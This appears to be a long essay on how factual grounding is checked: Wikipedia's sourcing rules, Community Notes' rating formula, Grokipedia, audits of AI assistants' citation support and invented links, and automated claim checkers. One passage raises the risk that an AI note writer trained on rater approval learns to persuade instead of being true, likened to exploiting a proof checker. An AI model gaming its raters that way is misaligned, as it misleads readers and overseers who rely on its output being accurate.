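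Someone who watched the ribbon-cutting at the Bob Marley Museum in 1986 therefore couldn't correct the opening date on Wikipedia from memory, but could cite the Gleaner's front page. An editor who preferred 1987 could cite the museum's website. The two would argue on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. Wikipedia also keeps past versions of the article, so a later reader could see when the year changed and which account changed it.

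Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same publishers, so they now maintain a public list of their conclusions. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, counted 880 web domains on it, with ratings that include "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Editors don't enforce the list strictly. In the Wikipedia articles the study examined, 2.9% of citations went to "generally unreliable" sources.

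Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to give each side of a dispute space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. If nearly every historian of a battle blames the general and one blames the weather, the article should be mostly about the general. A view that no reliable source takes seriously may get no space at all, however many people hold it. This lets editors describe a dispute without settling it, but the result depends on which sources they rate as reliable. If editors wrongly rated one side's newspapers as unreliable, that side's view would get too little space in every article on the subject.

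### What fact-checkers promise

Organisations must meet 31 criteria to join the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which lists them in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Independent assessors examine each applicant, and the network's advisory board reviews their assessment.

Members must identify their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. They must check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one exists. They must present evidence on both sides and apply the same standard whoever made the claim. Members can't support parties or candidates, and an organisation can't join if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work. Independent organisations must name every source that provides 5% or more of their revenue. Members must correct mistakes openly and tell readers how to complain to the network.

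The two-source rule would still accept 1987 as the date for the Marley museum, but a reader who had seen the Gleaner's front page could check the links, notice that it was missing and ask for a correction.

### How a Community Note gets published

Community Notes, the system that X (formerly Twitter) uses to add corrections to posts, is meant to work even among people who distrust one another's sources. Contributors write notes and rate other people's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A program then looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, gives the formula for predicting a rating:

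predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ reflects how favourable ratings are overall. The rater term i_u measures how generous rater u is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful note n is after accounting for the other terms. f_u and f_n are viewpoint scores for the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when the scores have the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ.

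The program works out all these numbers from the ratings, without being told a rater's politics. It searches for values that bring its predictions as close as possible to the ratings people gave. Raters who keep agreeing with each other tend to get similar viewpoint scores. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the positive and negative sides "camps".

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and viewpoint scores are +1 in camp A and −1 in camp B. Ninety people from A and ten from B rate two notes.

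| | Average from A | Average from B | Average from all 100 | Note term i_n | Note viewpoint f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note 1, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches the ratings exactly. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X shows a note only if its own term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. Note 1 fails the first two tests even though 90% of its raters found it helpful, while note 2 passes both with a lower average rating. A simple vote would have let the larger camp publish any note it wanted.

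The real program also penalises large values, which makes it cautious about notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. After k real ratings, note 2's term would be roughly

0.5 × k / (k + 9)

This is 0.26 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 after 36. The penalty stops a few early supporters from getting a note published, but a good note on an obscure post may never get 36 ratings.

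*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outsiders can reproduce X's decisions because X publishes the code and the ratings. They can also find faults. Laprevotte, for example, shows that an extra "helpful" rating from someone on the note's own side can lower the note's term. Rerunning the program can confirm that X counted the ratings correctly, but not that the raters were right.

### Few notes, often late

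Contributors wrote 857,256 notes between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or about 11%. Laprevotte cites research that found published notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, usually well after most people have seen it. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

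Meta has adopted X's Community Notes algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and publishes only 6% of proposed notes. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes covered 3% of the Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

The notes that do appear seem to be good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% were entirely accurate, and another that found reposts fell by 46% once a post had a note. Community Notes therefore resembles an assistant that answers very few questions but answers those with high accuracy.

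X has tried to raise coverage by letting AI programs propose notes, which human contributors still rate. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that since September 2025 these programs have helped raise the number of notes published each day by 86%. X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones in June 2026.

AI can write notes faster, but people still have to rate them. Of the notes waiting for more ratings, 54% have fewer than ten, the practical minimum for publication. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note, with some safeguards, once the evidence from its raters is stronger than the evidence behind at least five notes that X has already published. On past data, adding this rule to X's own would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. Five accounts working together could have pushed through 17.7% of the notes they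 targeted, up from 4.0%, while a single account could have blocked 5.6%, down from 24.4%.

### Rules for what an AI may state

AI assistants make far more statements than volunteers could rate. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes public standards for the systems themselves. It suggests a rule that an AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements it should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Judges could apply this rule without deciding whether a machine intended to deceive anyone.

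The standard could also rise as AI improves. In 2021, it might have been excusable for an assistant to take 1987 from the Marley museum's website, but it is less so for one that can search old newspapers in seconds.

Evans and colleagues want institutions to evaluate AI systems before release and while people are using them. These institutions would need some way to decide what is true, and political interests might take control of that process. Evans and colleagues warn that a truthfulness standard could then be used for censorship and propaganda. The damage could spread quickly, because one bad ruling might change the answers of every assistant that had to comply.

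### Agreement that is not truth

During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a right-wing influencer posted screenshots of changing vote counts as evidence that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt. DiResta, who studies online rumours, describes the response in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and AI programs proposed Community Notes, but none got enough approval to appear.

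When Community Notes withheld the correction, readers saw the rumour alone, on a subject where they badly needed a correction. A defender can say that withholding a correction doesn't endorse the rumour, but a rule that requires agreement between camps will tend to leave a falsehood uncorrected when one camp has a stake in it.

The rule can also let a false note through. The Marley museum's opening date is not a partisan issue, so a note that wrongly gave 1987 and cited the museum's own website would probably satisfy both sides. Their agreement is good evidence against a partisan mistake, which would normally divide them, but much weaker evidence against a mistake that both picked up from the same source.

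AI note writers could make this worse. Miller and colleagues trained one of the Community Writer's models on what people had found helpful, and the program deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. This saves raters' time, and another component checks the sources of notes on posts with images or video. But a model trained to win approval may learn what persuades raters as well as what is true, much as a model rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit the proof checker.

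The raters are also not a random sample of the public. Laprevotte cites evidence that contributors disproportionately flag and rate posts they disagree with. The formula can correct for this along only one line of disagreement, because each rater has a single viewpoint score. If people divide one way over taxes and another way over a foreign war, one number can't represent both divisions. The score also can't represent people who never take part. Wikipedia has a similar problem. Surveys by the foundation that hosts it have repeatedly found that most editors are men.

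### Who controls the procedure

Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from X and give them to users. In September 2026, however, six accounts run by X itself wrote 55% of the notes rated helpful, according to DiResta's *X handed fact-checking to the crowd. Then it became the crowd* (2026).

Miller and colleagues reply that these accounts use the same public interface as other AI writers, face the same quotas and need approval from the same human raters. DiResta accepts that the raters are still a real check, but argues that X has advantages in access and scale. X's program drafted about 240,000 notes in June to get about 3,600 published. An outsider would have to pay for the models and data that X's engineers can use for free. About 9% of the X accounts' notes are rated helpful, a similar rate to other leading AI writers, so their dominance seems to come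 mainly from volume.

A company that writes most of the published corrections has a lot of influence over which falsehoods get corrected, even if it can't publish a note by itself. But none of this shows that X's notes favour its owner, Elon Musk.

An owner can also abolish a procedure, as Meta did when it replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) points out in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote after the change. Governments can set up rivals, such as Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned alternative to Russian-language Wikipedia.

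Wikipedia's text is under a free licence, so if somebody took control of the site, its editors could copy the articles and carry on elsewhere. This gives it some protection. The licence also lets critics copy the articles and apply different rules, which is partly how Musk's encyclopedia began.

### Grokipedia as a rival baseline

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". A serious argument for the project is that if Wikipedia's editors rate sources with a bias, their neutrality policy will carry that bias into the articles, while a model that reads the sources itself need not follow their ratings. But the model still has to weigh the sources, and readers can't inspect or vote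 on how it does so.

At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Among the others, 11.7% cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times.

Musk could fairly object to a test based on Wikipedia's own blacklist. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used outside ratings, which combine several sets of expert judgments. Domains with a score of at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The gap is smaller, but it points the same way. (Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the Wikipedia organisation, but did this study independently.)

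Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on heavily edited topics in September 2026. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of citations to academic sources was about 2.7 times as large on Wikipedia, while the share to user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as large on Grokipedia. The 2025 study had found more academic sites among Grokipedia's most-cited domains, but it classified whole websites. The newer study classified each citation, so a scholarly book on Google Books counted as academic. Neither study measured which encyclopedia is more often right.

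The two also differ in how they correct mistakes. Grokipedia's readers can suggest changes, but Grok, xAI's language model, decides whether to make them. Grokipedia appears to have stopped updating on 24 April 2026. The website Lawfare examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found that none had been accepted or rejected in the previous three months, according to 凤凰网's *称要超越维基百科，马斯克的AI百科Grokipedia已三个多月无更新* (2026). One of the neglected suggestions was that SpaceX had gone public in June, according to a passage quoted in Masnick and Moody's *grokipedia*.

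By 30 September, Grok was rechecking articles and processing suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). For about five months before that, readers who found a mistake could only report it and wait, whereas on Wikipedia they could usually have corrected it themselves.

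## How often deployed assistants are right, and whether their citations support them

How much people need a better baseline, or a better way of correcting one, depends on how often assistants are wrong now and whether readers could detect the errors by following the links. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure both the share of answers that are correct and the support rate, which is the share of cited claims that the cited page supports. News reports often confuse these two measures.

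### Google's AI Overviews

Oumi put the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to Google Search in October 2025, and again in February 2026 after Google had moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The New York Times reported that the Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, but that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44).

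Longer Overviews are less likely to be fully supported, since every claim must be supported. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an Overview with two claims has an 81% chance of being fully supported, and one with six claims has only a 53% chance. So if Gemini 3 wrote longer Overviews than Gemini 2, length alone could explain part of the rise. Webb reports that the sources supported 67% of individual claims.

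Google's links usually point to a particular passage, and Oumi's checker compared the Overview with only those passages, not the whole page. A claim confirmed only elsewhere on the page would therefore count as unsupported. This reflects what a reader who looks only at the highlighted sentence would find, but it understates how often the page supports the claim. Oumi also dropped Overviews whose links it couldn't trace to a passage, so the support figures cover fewer than 4,326 questions.

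Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The wrong answers probably matter little here because, as Webb points out, Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's own cleaned version of it.

The objection to the test questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed. Everyday searches, such as when a supermarket closes, are easier, so Overviews are probably right more than 91% of the time in ordinary use. The New York Times estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour applies the 9% error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an Overview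 and were as hard as a SimpleQA question.

The Decoder also objects that nobody compared the Overviews with ordinary search results, which contain errors too. In one case the links were clearly better. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. According to the Overview, there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline about it appeared right below. Overviews might well do better than links on questions that no headline answers. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Caulfield told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine.

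Two tests give a rough estimate of how much searching helps. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 gave wrong answers 28% of the time without search, while Oumi found 9% of Overviews wrong. If the two tests are comparable, retrieval removed about two-thirds of the errors. According to The Decoder, Google Search was probably running a less capable version of Gemini 3, in which case retrieval removed an even larger share. This is good evidence for the engineers, but only on accuracy.

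### Research reports with many links

Most AI companies also offer "deep research" agents, which search the web many times for a single question and write a long report with links. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models as deep research agents. For the 11 commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94% to 100% of the links opened and 81% to 96% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims citing them much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

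Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, far below the previous version, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, down from 59% for GPT-5.2. But Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59%.

The scoring rules lower the support rate in several ways, so these figures probably don't mean that half of what the agents wrote was unfounded. The judge, a language model, gave a claim no credit if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The support rate can therefore be low even if every claim is true.

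Under the rules, the scoring program also assigns a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no link of their own. For example, a report might describe Marley's recording studio, his last years in the house and the museum's opening in 1986, in one sentence each, and end with a link to the Gleaner's front page. If the page confirms only the opening, the support rate is one in three, even if the model added the link to support just the last sentence. A model that links every sentence would therefore score better than one that links every paragraph, though both may have used their sources equally well.

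A sentence with two links has a different problem, because the judge assessed each link separately. Suppose an agent writes that Denmark exports more butter than Norway, and links to one page with the Danish figure and another with the Norwegian figure. The two pages together support the claim, but neither does alone, so the judge can mark both links as failures.

The results also depend on how much of each page the judge received. For the test of whether a page was on topic, Onweller and colleagues cut the text off after 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't give a limit for the support test. If it was the same, the judge could not have confirmed a claim taken from page 12 of a government report, because the text would have been cut off before that point.

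The sample may also be small. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but they report success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7%, which fit a set of 30 and are impossible with 130. With so few questions, I would not read much into a five-point gap between two models, but I would take a gap of nearly forty points seriously.

### When agents search more

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls (requests to search the web or open a page) two of the models could make.

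| Maximum tool calls | Support rate, GPT-5.4 | Support rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models get overloaded with information and mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

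That may be right, but the scoring rules could produce some of the same decline. An agent with more sources has more chances to write sentences that combine them, and the judge marks such sentences down. The top row is also uncertain because a report based on two tool calls contains few citations. GPT-5.4's rate of 78.6%, for example, could come from 11 supported claims out of 14. Its last fall, from 37% to 17%, follows a nearly flat stretch, so a few bad reports might account for it. The overall decline is more believable because it appears in both models. The experiment didn't measure whether more searching makes reports less true.

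A smaller experiment suggests one way this overload could work. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, ran a model small enough for a laptop on 63 research questions and varied how much of each source it received. The sources supported 45% of its cited claims when it received 400 characters from each, and 58% when it received 1,500. An agent that can take in 30,000 characters could receive 1,500 from each of 20 pages or 400 from each of 75, so searching more widely can leave it with less of each page.

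Longer extracts didn't help the model find the right sources. Chaganti took each question from a published paper and used that paper's references as the answer key. The model cited only about 40% of them, however much text it received. When Chaganti gave it the right papers, the support rate with 1,500 characters was still 58%. Finding good sources and reporting them faithfully seem to be separate problems, at least for a model this small.

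### Links to pages that never existed

Some of the links that assistants cite do not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) requested every address that ten models and agents had cited, then searched the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, for those that failed. An archived copy showed that the page had existed and since disappeared, and they counted addresses without one as invented.

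Between 5% and 18% of the cited web addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% looked invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode did worst. It cited an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report had about 15 that looked invented. For OpenAI's deep research agent, only 3.5% were apparently invented, and most of its dead links had once been real pages. For four other OpenAI models, every dead link looked invented, which suggests they were composing addresses rather than copying them from search results.

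Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they left out sites that block automated visitors. But the archive has gaps, and a real page it never saved would count as invented, so the true rates could also be lower.

A program can test a link by opening it. Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool that does this and let them replace the links that failed. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three models, and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The status of 10% to 20% of the links remained unclear, mostly because of paywalls and blocked visits. The tool helped GPT-5-nano, a very small model, much less because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected. Developers seem able to nearly eliminate invented links, as the engineering view predicts. Whether a page supports the claim that cites it is harder to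 check, because a program can't establish that by opening the page.

### Why a true answer can carry a wrong citation

A model can state a fact from its training data and then cite whichever page looks most relevant. It can also find a page that supports the fact but link to the one next to it in the search results.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues separate these failures using two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every listed source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it. Suppose an answer dates the Marley museum to 1986 and cites a travel blog that gives no date, but also lists the Gleaner's front page, which supports the date. The citation is wrong even though a listed source supports the statement.

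DeepTRACE put 303 questions to public search assistants and research agents in August 2025, and summarises their citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, at 79%, and only 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%, which is below the summary's range. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research agent reportedly had 58% of its citations right, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed.

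In long reports, a fact also passes through several steps. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which one program searches, another takes notes on the results, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. They compared each program's output only with the material that program had received, so they could tell where an error entered.

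Programs that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, in one system on 0.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a program that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes on 62% of sentences, but many of those sentences never reached the reader. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which it had the information but left out the link, gave too few links, or relied on notes that had none. These citation mistakes therefore made up about 58% of all the errors in AI-Q's reports (0.847 × 0.69).

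Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs. They told the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and they gave it original extracts instead of another program's notes. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by only 5%. The percentages are approximate, because the study used 20 questions and its automated verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of the sentences they both labelled. Still, the pattern makes sense, because each rewrite can drop the link between a claim and its source without making the sentence read any worse.

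### Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

People have also checked assistants by hand, usually on news and public affairs. The largest such audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Here too, serious sourcing problems (31%) were more common than major inaccuracies (20%). The companies have since replaced the models behind those assistants.

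A newer test had a similar result for accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) says the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers, as judged by AI programs that agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 9% for Google's Overviews, because Oumi checked only the fact that the question asked for, while Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if any date, number or attribution in it was wrong.

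Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* scores the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the sensitive topics. The most common failures concerned rules that had changed or that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some chatbots presented one nation's rules as if they applied to the whole United Kingdom. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily can reveal when an assistant gets a question wrong one day and right the next. Most tests miss such changes because they ask each question only once.

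Questions about voting rules should be easy to ground because an official website usually has the answer. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on seven AI services before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have made someone miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The services failed to answer 14% of the voting questions in English and 32% of the same questions in Spanish.

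McQue presented these findings to the companies for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the researchers had partly used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers had compared answers from that interface with answers from Claude's website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

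A separate audit from September, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), reported a similar figure. Of the answers to general questions in English, 6% were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. A further 16% were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, while Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November instead of 3 November.

But CyberScoop describes a 2026 retest in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which both models' error rates had fallen to zero. The models still linked to the state's election website less than 40% of the time, and ChatGPT usually gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor. The audits used different questions, places and definitions of an error, so they don't really contradict one another. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines and postal voting rules vary between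 states and even counties, and change with each election. A model can therefore easily find an official page for the wrong county or year.

### What would show that grounding works

The autumn 2026 audits mainly measure accuracy, while the support rates come from older models. None of the tests above covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon. Repeating Onweller and colleagues' test on current models would be a start, preferably with people reading each cited page in full and judging all of a sentence's links together.

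Readers also need to know whether supported answers are more often true, so a higher support rate alone wouldn't be enough. Oumi's February figures for AI Overviews come close to showing this. Of every 100 answers, about 40 were correct and fully supported, 51 were correct but not fully supported, and 9 were wrong, but the published figures don't show how many of those 9 were fully supported.

If 4 of the fully supported Overviews were wrong, a reader who accepted only fully supported ones would be right 40 times out of 44, or 91% of the time. That is no better than accepting every Overview, so checking the links would not have helped. If only 1 was wrong, the reader would be right 40 times out of 41, or 98% of the time, at a coverage of 41%. Grounding would then work as a filter, and developers could try to raise the coverage.

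Researchers could also test whether an assistant uses the pages it cites. They could invent an organisation, publish two versions of a page about it with different founding dates, and let the assistant retrieve one or the other. No model could know the date from training, so the assistant should give the date on the page it retrieved, and say "I don't know" if researchers remove the page. For real facts, they could ask the same questions with and without search and count the errors that retrieval removes and adds.

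Anyone can run these experiments on their own questions, but measuring how often ordinary users get a wrong answer or a useless link would require a random sample of real queries. Only Google, OpenAI and the other companies that run these assistants can supply one.

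## Whether automated checkers can catch the remaining errors

People can check a few hundred answers against the pages they cite, but an assistant that answers millions of questions a day needs another program to do it.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Two early systems set the pattern. FActScore (2023) broke model-written biographies into short statements and counted how many of them Wikipedia supported. SAFE (2024) looked for evidence with Google Search instead. Later checkers mostly follow similar steps:

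1. Select the sentences that state something checkable.
2. Make each one readable on its own, so that "It opened five years later" becomes "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986".
3. Split it into single claims.
4. Find evidence, either on the cited page or by searching.
5. Judge each claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) takes the first three steps in this order and lets the program skip a sentence that it can't make self-contained. Selection matters because a program that treats examples and hypotheticals as factual claims will penalise a model unfairly, as *DecMetrics* (2025) explains. Some sentences can't be checked on their own. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is.

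Splitting can change the verdict. Take the false sentence "Marley died on 11 May 1981, the day Edward Seaga opened the Bob Marley Museum."

| Claims after splitting | Verdicts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Contradicted | 0 of 1 |
| "Marley died on 11 May 1981" and "Edward Seaga opened the Bob Marley Museum" | Both supported | 2 of 2 |
| "Marley died on 11 May 1981" and "Edward Seaga opened the Bob Marley Museum on 11 May 1981" | One supported, one contradicted | 1 of 2 |

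In the middle row, a false sentence gets a perfect score because the split dropped its only error, the date of the opening. To avoid this, *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a core statement with its qualifiers attached. However, a longer claim can then fail because the evidence doesn't mention one of its details.

### How accurate the verdicts are

A "supported" verdict tends to be more reliable than an "unsupported" one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 300 claims already judged by VeriScore, a checker that searches the web. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A likely reason is that one good passage is enough to support a claim, while a failed search may only mean that the checker looked in the wrong place.

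A checker's verdict also depends on what the developer asks it to do. Suppose an answer key says "1986" and an assistant answers "1986, on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death". A checker that looks for support in the key will reject the added detail, even though it is true. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, collected human labels for 900 answers and found such false alarms in many automated methods. For most combinations of checker and answering model, asking whether the answer was factually correct, rather than whether the key supported all of it, brought the verdicts closer to the human labels.

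Developers can check claims with a small model trained for the task or a large general one. Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck, a small checker, with 12 general models on examples from 14 earlier tests. MiniCheck scored 81.2 out of 100 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.0 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. MiniCheck did notably worse than the best model on claims that require combining several facts.

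Two checkers with the same overall score can make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five cheap models that return only a verdict and a probability. On 2,675 responses that models had written from a supplied document, Perplexity's small checker and OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Sol both scored about 83%, the average of their accuracy on faulty responses and on sound ones. Perplexity's checker missed 31.5% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Perplexity's checker cost less than 1% as much to run as GPT-6 Sol.

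Small checkers work best on responses with many errors. Perplexity's checker caught 96% of the responses with three or more marked errors, but only 57% of those with one. Its accuracy was 85% on responses by Llama 2 models but 54%, barely better than chance, on responses by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol was about 80% accurate on both groups. If better models make fewer and subtler errors, a checker that works well today may do badly on next year's assistants.

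A checker's stated confidence doesn't reliably show which of its verdicts are right. Across all the kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in most of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Made-up references are easier to catch. *CiteCheck* (2026) reached 88.9% accuracy with its best model and did very well on references that matched no real publication.

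Researchers who use a checker to measure something else often know little about its accuracy. Chaganti ran two small checkers on the same 9,226 cited claims. Both labelled about half of the claims as supported, but their verdicts matched on only 74.9% of them, and Chaganti had no human labels to show which checker was right when they differed. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. If 90 verdicts in a random sample of 100 are right, the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

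### One checker and 1,000 claims

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 60 are false. A checker catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 893 | 12 | 905 |
| Discarded | 47 | 48 | 95 |

The error rate falls from 6% to 1.3% (12 out of 905), which is a large gain for one extra step. But almost half of the discarded claims are true, because false claims are rare to begin with and even a low rate of false alarms removes about as many true claims as false ones.

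This hypothetical checker is rather better than the ones Liu and colleagues tested. The rates in that test are for whole responses, not single claims, but they give a rough idea of the choice a developer faces.

| Checker | True claims discarded | False claims passed | Error rate among passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's small checker | 30 | 19 | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 271 | 4 | 0.5% |

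GPT-6 Sol accepts far fewer false claims but also rejects more than a quarter of the true ones. It is the better choice only if a false claim does more than about 16 times as much harm as a true claim does good.

### When two checkers miss the same claims

A second checker could catch some of the false claims that the first one missed. If it also misses 20% of false claims, and its misses are independent of the first checker's, only about 2 of the 12 surviving false claims will get past it. If it misses exactly the same claims as the first, it will catch none of the 12. The second checker may also discard up to about 45 more true claims.

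Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If each checker misses 20% of the false claims, the chance that both miss the same one is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models drawn from 15, on five sets of claims. For the models' own yes-or-no verdicts, the average correlation was about 0.25 after adjusting for their tendency to answer yes too often. At that correlation, both checkers miss 8% of the false claims, or about 5 of the 60. Adding the second checker still more than halves the number of errors, but twice as many remain as with independent checkers.

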